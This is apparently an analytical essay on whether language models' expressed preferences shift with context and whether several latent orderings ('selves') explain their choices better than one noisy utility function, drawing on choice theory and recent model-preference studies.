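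These experiments confirm, with forced choices and newer models, that the values a model expresses depend on context. They also weaken a stronger claim by Kovač and colleagues, that a model's values in one context reveal little about its values in another. With a correlation of 0.96, a model's values in one context are a good guide to its values in another, at least for outcomes as different as a gift of one dollar and a nuclear war. Unrelated text may matter less than a change of task, since Mazeika and colleagues' software logs barely changed the utilities. But the models and measures differ too much from those in the 2023 study to be sure.

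### Sharing money and trading currency

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, reports large shifts in how open-weight models divide money in the dictator game. One player offers another a share of a pot. If the second player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most models offered close to half under at least some descriptions of the game, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

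To measure this aversion to inequality, the paper uses a value function from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For an offer *p* of up to half the pot,

v(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α(1 − 2*p*)

The first term is the share the player keeps, and the second is a penalty for keeping more than the other player gets. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so the player prefers to split evenly if α is above 0.5. The paper reports its estimates of α as logarithms, which convert to between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper's benchmark for people is about 0.42.

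A single α can't describe some of these models, because their offers depended on how the prompt described their role. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 51% when told that it was Player A, 29% when the pot was to be divided "between us", and 6% when it was advising Player A. But the advising prompt also said that Player A wants as many points as possible, and a model that simply followed this instruction would offer almost nothing.

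Cook and colleagues also hid the dictator game inside other situations, which they call masking. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The arithmetic is the same, and the most profitable discount is zero. Llama 4 Scout, which had offered about 45% of the pot as a player, gave no discount. Masking usually moved models toward self-interest, but not always. Phi 4 still gave away about half when the prompt described selling leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance. Gemma 3, which had offered nothing in the original game, offered about 13% when the prompt was about rent.

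The models often recognized the original game and cited research on how people play it. Their written reasoning suggests that one reason masking changed their answers may be that it drew them away from this research. But masking also changes who owns the money. In the dictator game, the pot belongs to nobody until the dictator divides it, whereas the currency belongs to the trader from the start. Someone who would split a windfall evenly with a stranger has no reason to sell euros at half price, so different answers here are not a preference reversal.

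Personas had much less effect. The models played the original game as 60 invented Americans, each with an age, a job, an education and a short character sketch. The choice of persona accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for less than 6% in each of six other models. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it still offered 45% and justified the offer by citing professional values.

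Explicit characters had little effect, which is a little surprising if the currency deal worked by making the model act like a selfish trader. But a secretary from Georgia isn't obviously more or less generous than an accountant. Kovač and colleagues had more success when they told models directly which values a character held. Many of the chat models they tested then scored higher on those values, though some hardly changed.

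### Writing for an audience

A model may choose Brazil over Switzerland in a vlog because Brazil makes for a better vlog, just as a speechwriter can work for two rival candidates without changing their own politics. The shifts between tasks would then reflect skill in writing for an audience rather than a change of values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or it guessed what the user expects, and argue that the choices depend on context either way. That is a fair reply for anyone who relies on those choices, but it leaves open whether the model has more than one set of preferences.

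Some details of the experiment support the objection. The user is supposed to deliver the vlog script, so when the prompt asks which country "you" prefer, the answer may reflect the user's preference rather than the model's. The utility questions have the same ambiguity, since "You owe someone $10,000" could describe the person posting on Reddit. Claude ranked debts and a US housing market crash higher when it wrote for Reddit, and both make more sense as material for a post than as things Claude wants.

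The paper includes a replication that tests part of the objection. Llama 3.3 70B was again told that it was writing a Reddit post or a vlog, but it could reply only with a short tag naming its choice. Its choices differed significantly between tasks in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22 when it wrote first. So the model's choices can shift with the task even when it doesn't write a draft. Its answers were also steadier without the writing, which makes shifts easier to detect, but the shifts were not larger. Going from the neutral prompt to the vlog moved the North-South gap by 1.0 position instead of 2.0. When Qwen3 30B repeated the utility experiment with tag-only replies, the median factor for exchange rates fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

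Writing therefore seems to enlarge the shifts without being their only source. But the replication does not answer the objection, because a model told that it is writing a Reddit post can choose what suits a Reddit post without writing any of it.

The factual questions look like a better test, since a country's life expectancy is the same for a vlogger as for a reporter. Across all five models, 31% of the comparisons between tasks on factual questions were significant. When Llama 3.3 70B answered with only a tag, its choices about life expectancy differed in nine of the ten comparisons. Neither an attempt to please different audiences nor a change of values easily explains this, because life expectancy is a matter of fact. The task may instead affect how reliably the model recalls facts.

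These factual shifts may also be small. In the replication, every Northern country ranked above every Southern one for life expectancy in all five tasks, so the rankings changed only within each group. Claude's shifts may be small too. Its choices about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between tasks. But in the paper's detailed results, which appear to pool the five tasks, the same country won every time in 104 of the 105 pairs, excluding trials that depended on the order. The exception was Saudi Arabia against the United States. If the results do pool the tasks, all the significant differences must come from that pair.

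A cleaner test would use a choice that the audience never sees. Suppose a model writing a vlog also has to decide privately which of two hospitals, each in a different country, should receive a donation. If the task affects only the script, the model should choose the same hospital as it would under a neutral prompt. If the donation changes too, writing for an audience is a poor explanation for the change, unless the model is choosing what it predicts the user would prefer.

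### Is a neutral prompt really neutral?

The speechwriter comparison assumes that the model has a view of its own to set aside. A prompt with no task seems the natural place to look for that view, but Kovač and colleagues argue that no such prompt exists, because any use of a model induces some perspective.

Neutral prompts don't give the average of a model's answers across tasks. In the utility experiment, an outcome's rank under the neutral prompt differed from its rank in the other tasks by about 2.7 positions on average. The figure was 3.0 for Reddit and 2.3 for each of the other three tasks, so only Reddit was further from the rest. The models' reasoning about countries also had a distinct style under the neutral prompt. It was formal, its vocabulary was close to that of the news articles, and it contained more hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "might", than in any other task. The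 neutral prompt also came with a separate message telling the model to pick a winner and never to call two countries equal.

But someone's sincere opinion of Switzerland need not be the average of what they would write in a school essay and on Reddit. The neutral prompt is also a special case, because the default assistant persona normally answers when the user sets no other task. Neutral answers are therefore a reasonable guide to that persona's preferences.

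Preferences measured in one task describe the whole model only if they also govern its choices in other tasks. The broad order of outcomes meets this condition, since nuclear war stays near the bottom whatever the model is writing. But the model's ranking of countries by their vibes changes with the task, so there is no more reason to treat its neutral answer as its own view than the answer it gives in a vlog.

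## What would several selves predict that noise or one utility function would not?

The claim that a model contains several selves predicts nothing unless it limits when a new self can be added. Without such limits, if a model ranks countries one way for a vlog, another way under a neutral prompt and a third way for Reddit, each ranking can be assigned to its own self. Any result would then fit the claim, so no evidence could count for or against it.

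### Enough selves can explain any choices

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) proved that multiple preference orderings can explain any pattern of choices, however erratic. If someone picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a list of *n* options, *n* − 1 orderings are enough to explain the picks, as long as the ordering can change from menu to menu.

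The proof starts with any option *b* that the person does not pick from the full list. For every other option *a*, it uses an ordering that ranks *a* first and *b* second, which makes *n* − 1 orderings. If the person picks an option other than *b* from a menu, the ordering with that option first explains the choice. If the person picks *b*, the menu must lack some option, because the person does not pick *b* from the full list. The ordering with that missing option first then explains the choice, because *b* ranks highest among the options on the menu.

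Suppose a model prefers a forest project to a library, the library to a clinic, and the clinic to the forest, and picks the forest when it can have any of the three. No single ordering can explain all of these choices, but two together can. "Forest, library, clinic" explains every choice except the clinic over the forest, which "clinic, library, forest" explains.

The test is therefore how many orderings a choice pattern needs. As the number of options, *n*, grows, the share of possible patterns that fewer than *n* − 1 orderings can explain shrinks toward zero. With 20 options, a pattern that needs only two orderings is highly unusual, but if a pattern needs 19, describing it as the product of 19 orderings explains nothing.

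Kalai and colleagues admit that counting orderings is a crude test. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a simple rule, but explaining their choices from a list of 16 wines takes four orderings. The count also leaves out when each ordering applies. In an example they take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken over steak, but picks steak if frog's legs are also on the menu. Two orderings explain this well partly because the rule for switching between them is simple.

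Selves that decide jointly raise the same problem. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine typically can't test the theory without limiting the number of selves, because adding selves can explain any pattern of choices. The paper measures irrationality by counting breaches of a consistency rule, under which an option chosen from a large menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), adds that, under one further technical assumption, at most five selves, each with its own utility function, are typically needed to explain each breach.

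Fixing the number of selves rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose a model picks Ann from a shortlist of Ann, Ben and Cleo, picks Ben when Dan joins the list, and picks Cleo when Eve joins as well. Each choice ranks a different one of the original three above the other two, so each requires a different ordering, and two selves can't explain all three. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) generates a similar pattern with a single fixed procedure that eliminates some options by one criterion and then picks the best of the rest by another. So a pattern that would take three selves to explain may still come from one chooser with a two-step rule.

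### Recording the frame

Most experiments on language models keep the options fixed and vary the frame. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, model this kind of choice as depending on both the set of options *A* and the frame *f*. They pay special attention to choosers for whom each frame triggers a single preference ordering. Such a chooser's preferences can change in any way between frames, but its choices within each frame must be consistent.

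The theory rules out nothing unless the observer records the frames, because an observer who knows only which options someone sometimes picks, and may assume any frames, can fit every possible record. A record that omits the frames can also be misleading. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser who ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* and takes the best one available in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. An observer who ignores moods sees *y* sometimes win against *x* and sometimes against *z*, but never when all three are available. No single preference relation produces this pattern, but an observer who records the moods can explain all the choices with two opposite orderings.

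Experimenters who work with language models write the prompts, so they always know the frame. But they can also invent any number of frames, and positing a separate self for each frame explains as little as positing one for each menu of options. The multiple-selves account starts to explain a model's choices when a few preference orderings fit those choices across many frames.

Three options have six possible orderings. If each of three frames produced one of the six at random, there would be a 44% chance of seeing at most two different orderings. With 12 frames, the chance is

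[15 × (2¹² − 2) + 6] / 6¹² ≈ 0.00003

There are 15 ways to choose two orderings out of six, and for each pair there are 2¹² − 2 ways to assign both of them across 12 frames. In 6 additional cases, every frame gives the same ordering.

Finding only two orderings across 12 frames would count against random orderings, but one stable ordering with two nearly tied options would also produce that result. The two orderings would then differ only in which of the tied options came first. The result favors two selves only if the orderings disagree about pairs on which the model chooses decisively in each frame. If separate selves handle the writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues compared, those selves mostly agree, since the overall order of outcomes barely changed between tasks.

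Salant and Rubinstein also warn against counting relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not inconsistent, because each match is a different outcome. The same goes for a model that picks different countries for different audiences, if it is choosing what to put in the script.

### How consistent selves produce a cycle

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May argued that utility functions can't describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. His paper, *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, combines evidence of cycles in people's choices with a theory that predicts them whenever people judge options by many criteria.

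Suppose a person is comparing three jobs on pay, interest and commute, and prefers one job to another if it is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the jobs rank *x*, *y*, *z* on pay, *y*, *z*, *x* on interest, and *z*, *x*, *y* on commute. The person then prefers *x* to *y* because of pay and commute, *y* to *z* because of pay and interest, and *z* to *x* because of interest and commute. These preferences form a cycle, even though the ranking on each criterion is consistent.

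With voters in place of criteria, this is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the 18th century. May extended it to choices that vary from one occasion to the next, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* recounts. Suppose a model has three selves with these rankings, and one of them, chosen at random with equal probability, answers each question. The model then picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*, each two-thirds of the time.

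A single noisy ordering can't produce a cycle of clear majorities, in which the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Even in the loosest specification that *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests, the chooser follows its ranking at least half the time in every comparison. Three steady majorities that form a cycle would therefore be evidence against a single ordering, however noisy, and would leave several consistent selves as a possible explanation.

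*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of how a preference cycle can seem reasonable. Jim, a student, meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. Jim begins to doubt her rationality, but she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the place closer to where she is. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and the cycle appears only when the choices from all three days are added together.

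### The most that a mixture can do

A mixture of orderings can produce a cycle, but not a strong one. Write P(*xy*) for the probability of choosing *x* over *y*. Any mixture of orderings has to satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(*xy*) + P(*yz*) − P(*xz*) ≤ 1

The inequality holds for a single self that makes no errors, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. If it ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it must also rank *x* above *z*, so the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it has at most one of those first two preferences, the left side is at most 1. The inequality also holds for a mixture of such selves, because the mixture's probabilities are weighted averages of theirs.

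In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, P(*xz*) is one-third, so the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, and the cycle just passes. With majorities of 80%, the left side is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the cycle fails. No mixture of orderings can produce the second cycle, however many selves there are. The account can therefore be proved wrong, which it could not be when every menu could have its own self.

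Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who fails the test even though his majority preferences form no cycle. He picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No timetable could explain these percentages by distance, because someone who chose by distance and matched the first two would have to pick the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

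The table compares a mixture of error-free selves with one ordering whose error rate can differ from pair to pair. The middle two rows use examples from *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026).

| *x* over *y* | *y* over *z* | *x* over *z* | One noisy ordering | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Possible | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Possible, if *x* and *z* are hard to compare | Impossible |
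| 67% | 67% | 33% | Impossible | Just possible |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Impossible | Impossible |

Many real results fit both accounts. In snack choices that Si reanalyzed, people picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one ranking and made more errors only when two snacks were closer in value, people would have picked KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. Chocolate and fruit may be hard to compare, or people may have different rankings. All three percentages would result if 39% of people put fruit first, 58% put it last, and 3% put it between the two chocolates. Si found that differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did. For a single model, the corresponding explanation would be that one self prefers chocolate and another prefers fruit.

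Allowing the selves to make errors helps explain the 90-90-60 pattern, because the errors can be concentrated on one pair. It doesn't help explain the 80% cycle, because an error rate below 50% pulls percentages toward 50. The selves' true preferences would have to form an even stronger cycle than the one in the data.

A defender of the mixture could also reject the inequality's assumption that the same mix of selves answers all three questions. If the options themselves bring out different selves, so that mentioning a clinic brings out one and mentioning a library another, any cycle is possible again. Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The defender would then need to explain which options bring out which self, and that explanation should hold for new options too.

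### A pass is weaker evidence than a failure

For up to five options, a set of choice percentages fits some mixture of orderings exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. Six or more options require further conditions. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, report that the full set of conditions contains 40 inequalities for five options, 910 for six and 87,472 for seven. Nobody could check them all for Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes, but one triple that clearly fails is enough to rule out a mixture.

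People's choices rarely break the limits. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including May's, and found that only four broke the limits by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance would produce. They then had 18 students choose between gambles, 20 times for each pair. Only one student clearly broke the limits, in two of three sets of gambles. These results are good evidence that people's preferences seldom form true cycles, but poor evidence that people have several selves, because one stable ordering with ordinary errors usually stays within the limits too.

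The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models always passes this test, because each full set of values it draws gives an ordering of the options. A single noisy utility function of this kind is therefore mathematically a mixture of orderings, but it spreads its probability over many orderings, most of them small variations on one ranking. A mixture that represents several selves must have only a few orderings, and they must differ in ways that independent noise around one ranking would not reproduce.

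Percentages for separate pairs can't always distinguish several selves from noise. Suppose a model has two equally likely selves, one ranking *x*, *y*, *z* and the other ranking *z*, *y*, *x*. It picks each option half the time in every pair, as if it were tossing a coin. But if one self answers all three questions in a run, only two patterns of answers appear. Coin tosses would produce all eight patterns equally often, including two cycles.

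Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, uses the same point to criticize the triangle inequality test. He imagines someone who answers three related questions in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks the answers form a cycle, and in the other 34 they form the opposite cycle. Every block is inconsistent, but the totals across blocks are 66%, 66% and 34%. These totals pass the test and nearly match those that three consistent selves would produce. He proposes looking at the whole pattern of answers in each block instead.

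Asking each question twice within a block also separates errors from changes of preference. If the chance of an error is *e*, two answers from the same self differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 18% of the repeated answers differ, the error rate is about 10%. If answers differ between blocks much more often than 18% of the time, that suggests the preferences have changed.

### When does the self change?

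The prompt might determine which self makes a choice, a random draw might determine it, or all the selves might contribute to every choice. These versions of the account make different predictions, so evidence for one can count against another.

If the context selects the self, repeats of one prompt should mostly agree, and the large differences should appear between prompts. Jim's adviser, for example, is completely predictable on any given day. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4.1 took the safe option every time under gain wording, which fits this version. It took the safe option 38% of the time under loss wording, which fits less obviously, but that figure pools four hazards, and the model could still have been steady on each of them. However, a single value function with a moving reference point also predicts steady repeats and large shifts between prompts, so steadiness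 alone doesn't favor the explanation with several selves.

If the self that governs each run is chosen at random, repeated runs of one prompt should split into groups. Suppose a cautious self takes the safe option 90% of the time, a bold self takes it 10% of the time, and each governs half of all runs. Over many runs, the model takes the safe option half the time, as it would if it chose by coin flip. But if the same self answers two such questions in one run, the answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for coin flips.

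If one self speaks throughout a conversation, later answers should agree with earlier ones. But a model can also read its earlier answers and try to match them. An experimenter can avoid this by stopping a run after the model has written some reasoning but before it has chosen anything, then continuing that text many times with a different question each time. The model then makes each choice without seeing the others. If the opening has settled which self is speaking, choices that follow the same opening should still resemble each other more than choices that follow different openings.

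Experiments that accept only a single-letter answer can't test this version, because there is no random step before the letter is sampled that could select different selves in different runs.

Psychologists disagree about how long such a state lasts in people. Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats each answer as a fresh draw, and they put unrelated questions between repeats to make this assumption realistic. Birnbaum prefers to assume that preferences stay fixed within a block. When he reanalyzed their data, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in blocks that were closer together in time, which fresh draws would not produce. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) dispute his statistical tests in *Reply*, arguing that the tests' false-alarm rate is unknown. Experiments on models can settle this by design, because a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one.

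Compromise is the telltale sign that the selves combine. Suppose a cautious self gives three investments, *x*, *y* and *z*, utilities of 10, 7 and 0, and a bold self gives them 0, 7 and 10. The sums are 10, 14 and 10, so the model picks *y*, which is neither self's favorite. If one self at a time were in charge, the model would pick *y* from all three only by mistake. Most experiments on models use pairs of options, which can't show this clearly.

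A model that compromises between two selves by always adding the same two utilities behaves exactly like a model with one utility function, namely their sum. The idea of two selves adds something only if their weights change with the prompt or they combine by a rule other than addition. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 candidates, it would take more than 40 orderings to explain these choices if a single self made each one, but two opposed considerations that the voter balances every time explain them naturally.

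Voting is another such rule. If the three selves behind the voting paradox vote on every question, the model always picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Random errors could reduce this to a cycle at 80%. The 80% cycle therefore refutes selves that take turns at random but not selves that vote, so a test of "several selves" has to specify which version it is testing. Voting selves can be tested in other ways. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues, 2022) considers a chooser who may accept several options from a menu, namely those that enough of its inner voters support. An option that this chooser accepts from a large menu must also be acceptable on every smaller menu that includes it, whatever share of the votes is required.

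### A self or an isolated bias?

Even a large and repeatable shift may only be a quirk. Position bias affects every topic and recurs whenever two options are closely matched, but a tendency to pick whichever option comes first doesn't rank the options. A self should have a preference between the library and the park that stays the same when their order is swapped.

A self should also be consistent across individual choices. If loss wording elicits a risk-seeking self, the model's choices under that wording on half the pairs should predict its choices on the other half better than its choices under gain wording do. Otherwise, the wording has disrupted the model's preferences without replacing them with another consistent set.

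If a model has several selves, the same preferences should return when the context does, even in a new conversation or with the task reworded. Llama 3.3 70B's vlog answers partly support this, since their unusually small North-South gap remained when the instruction was reworded.

The most demanding prediction of the several-selves account is that unrelated choices shift together. Prospect theory already predicts that loss wording changes attitudes to risk, but not that it changes patience or generosity. Suppose six of 12 frames make a model cautious and six of the 12 make it patient. If the two effects are unrelated, the chance that they fall on the same six frames is 1 in 924.

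Coordinated shifts in preference can still come from one chooser with a changing parameter. Birnbaum describes a person who values five gambles by a single formula with one adjustable number, which controls how much weight small probabilities get. As that number falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the ranking goes from A, B, C, D, E to B, C, A, D, E, then to D, C, E, B, A, and finally to E, D, C, B, A. Someone who counted each ranking as a separate self would wrongly infer four selves, since the same formula produces all of the rankings.

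Intermediate prompts would help to distinguish two selves from one self with a setting that changes with the prompt. Suppose one prompt produces the ranking A, B, C, D, E, another produces the reverse, and an experimenter writes prompts that move gradually from the first to the second. If there is one self with a changing setting, the model should pass through the rankings in between. If two selves take turns, each run should follow one of the two original rankings, and the share of runs that follow each should change with the prompt. But two selves that always combine, with weights that depend on the prompt, could also produce the intermediate rankings. In that case, it may never be possible to tell from choices alone whether there are two selves or one.

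## Do several orderings fit models' choices better than one noisy ordering?

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this and got different answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young conclude that a model often holds several orderings at once, and they compare such a model to a parliament. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues find that most of the sets of moral choices they collected fit no mixture of orderings.

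### Cities, isotopes, jokes and lives

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. Two tasks have right answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the third, the model picks the funnier of two jokes. In the fourth, it decides which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. These people come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human opinions about such crashes. Each item in this task combines a type of person, such as an executive or a pregnant woman, with details such as whether they are crossing legally.

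Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. The models answered each pair repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders.

The study first asks whether one noisy ordering could have produced these answers. It relies on a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. The rule applies whenever P(*xy*) and P(*yz*) are both at least one-half, and it requires

P(*xz*) ≥ max[P(*xy*), P(*yz*)]

Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time. If only the distance between two items on a single scale determines how reliably the model picks the better one, it must pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time, because those two are the furthest apart. A rate of 60% would violate this rule but satisfy its weak version, which requires only that the model pick *x* over *z* at least half the time and so rules out only cycles.

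Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average win rates and then averaged the shortfall over all 19,600 groups of three. Even a model with one ordering would show some shortfall, because a finite sample of answers never matches the true probabilities exactly. To find out how much to expect, they fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. The curve can have any shape as long as a bigger gap never lowers the probability. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers from a model with one ordering, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. (The method is approximate, and works best when the items' scores are close together.)

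In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than one noisy ordering would produce. Analyzing each wording and each order separately gave the same result, so it doesn't come from mixing prompts. The size of the excess varied widely. It was typically 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

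### One utility function can break the rule

The paper treats these results as evidence against any single utility function with random noise. It states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and gives Thurstone's as an example. That is true only if every option is equally noisy. The version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can easily violate strong stochastic transitivity.

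Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Then

P(*xy*) = Φ[1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²)] = Φ(7.07) ≈ 1

P(*yz*) = Φ[1 / √(0.1² + 5²)] = Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58

P(*xz*) = Φ[2 / √(0.1² + 5²)] = Φ(0.40) ≈ 0.66

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be about 1, so this chooser falls 34 points short even though it has a single utility function. This could happen in ordinary cases, for example if a model knows the sizes of two cities well but has only a vague idea of the third's.

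People break the rule too, even when nobody would suspect them of having several sets of values. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other one had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when its shape was different. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and inmates comparing them with each other picked each one half the time. The accuracy differed because some pairs of rectangles are harder to compare, not because the inmates held two opinions about area. Female túngara frogs choosing between mating calls break the rule in the same way.

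He and Natenzon show that Thurstone's model with unequal noise guarantees only moderate transitivity, in which P(*xz*) must be larger than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. The example above passes, since 0.66 is larger than 0.58. This rule would therefore be a fairer test of whether a model has one utility function.

Some of the models' choices might also fail the moderate rule. In one case, gpt-oss-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If all three majorities are real, no single ordering can explain them, however unequal the noise. The paper's detailed results cover strong transitivity and a related rule, both stricter than the moderate rule, but not how often clear cycles occur.

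*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) presents a test that assumes choices violate weak transitivity until the data show otherwise. Rejecting that assumption is evidence for an ordering, whereas most tests keep an ordering if there are too few data to reject it. There is no version for strong transitivity yet.

### Fitting several orderings at once

To find out whether several orderings do better, Chawla and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a score θ and sets the probability of choosing *x* over *y* to exp(θ_x) / [exp(θ_x) + exp(θ_y)]. This is the same formula that turns the scores for two tokens into probabilities at temperature 1. Their mixture version has up to five sets of scores. For each comparison, the model draws set *k* with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows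 the scores in that set. The overall probability is

P(*xy*) = Σ_k π_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_yk − θ_xk))]

For example, suppose a model uses one set of scores that puts *x* ahead by 2 in 70% of comparisons, and another that puts *y* ahead by 2 in the rest. Under either set, it has a 10% chance of choosing by coin toss. The model then picks *x* 84% of the time under the first set and 16% under the second, or 64% overall.

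A mixture with five orderings may give nearly all its weight to one of them, so the paper reports an effective number of orderings:

*k* = exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k)

Two equally weighted orderings give a value of 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The table shows the result for each model and task. An asterisk marks estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
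|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The human answers to the moral dilemmas are a useful check on the method because they come from many people who presumably disagree. The method splits them into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of 2.57 orderings. The largest ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second is roughly the opposite, ranking doctors and executives above children and pregnant women, a disagreement that does not show in the average ranking.

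Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on the same dilemmas about whom to save, and it resembles the largest human ordering, with a correlation of 0.68. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, has about two, and neither matches the human orderings or has a clear theme. But Gemma 4 has about three orderings for how funny jokes are. If these orderings are selves, they belong to particular tasks.

The table also confirms that a model can break strong transitivity without having several orderings. Gemma 4's shortfall on the moral dilemmas was typically 3.3 points larger than one noisy ordering should produce, yet one ordering is enough for the mixture to describe its choices. OLMo 3 7B's excess on half-lives, 7.7 points, was one of the largest of all, and one ordering is enough there too.

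### Better predictions, but of what rival?

A model with five sets of scores for 50 items has 254 adjustable numbers, compared with 49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so it will fit almost any data more closely. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group using models fitted to the other four.

The mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, even when the single ordering also allowed for coin tosses. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. By the paper's own estimates, five of the seven models have well over one ordering for jokes, and four do for cities, including OLMo 3 7B with 4.86. These estimates contradict the paper's explanation for the weak results, which is that models have close to one ordering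 on those two tasks. The extra orderings on those tasks seem to help little in predicting new comparisons.

The moral dilemmas and half-lives are better evidence that equal noise around one ordering is too simple a description. But the comparison omits the most important alternative here, a single utility function with a separate noise level for each item. That model would need about 100 numbers and might account for much of the same improvement. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items.

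The paper tested whether its method can recover orderings put into simulated data. With one ordering, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, it still got the most heavily weighted ordering right, but it was less accurate about the minor ones and underestimated how often the simulated model tossed a coin. It also performed poorly when there were many similar orderings or when coin tosses dominated. The paper says that recovery is good for up to four orderings, although its main simulations used one, two, three and five. The figures near the ceiling of five, such as DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas, are therefore the least reliable in the table.

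All the simulated data came from mixtures. A more revealing check would be to simulate one utility function with unequal noise and count the orderings the method finds.

### Three places for Denver

Such a check might find patterns like those in the city comparisons. Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, ranks third, nearly level with New York, in two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B (with weights of 29% and 12%), but 41st in the most heavily weighted ordering. About 13.8% of the groups of three cities that include Denver break strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. (An appendix puts the overall rate at 42%, presumably because it counts violations differently.) Qwen 2.5 14B places Louisville just as inconsistently.

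Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 has probably learned something unreliable about Denver, and its errors are no reason to think it has one self that values Denver's size and another that doesn't.

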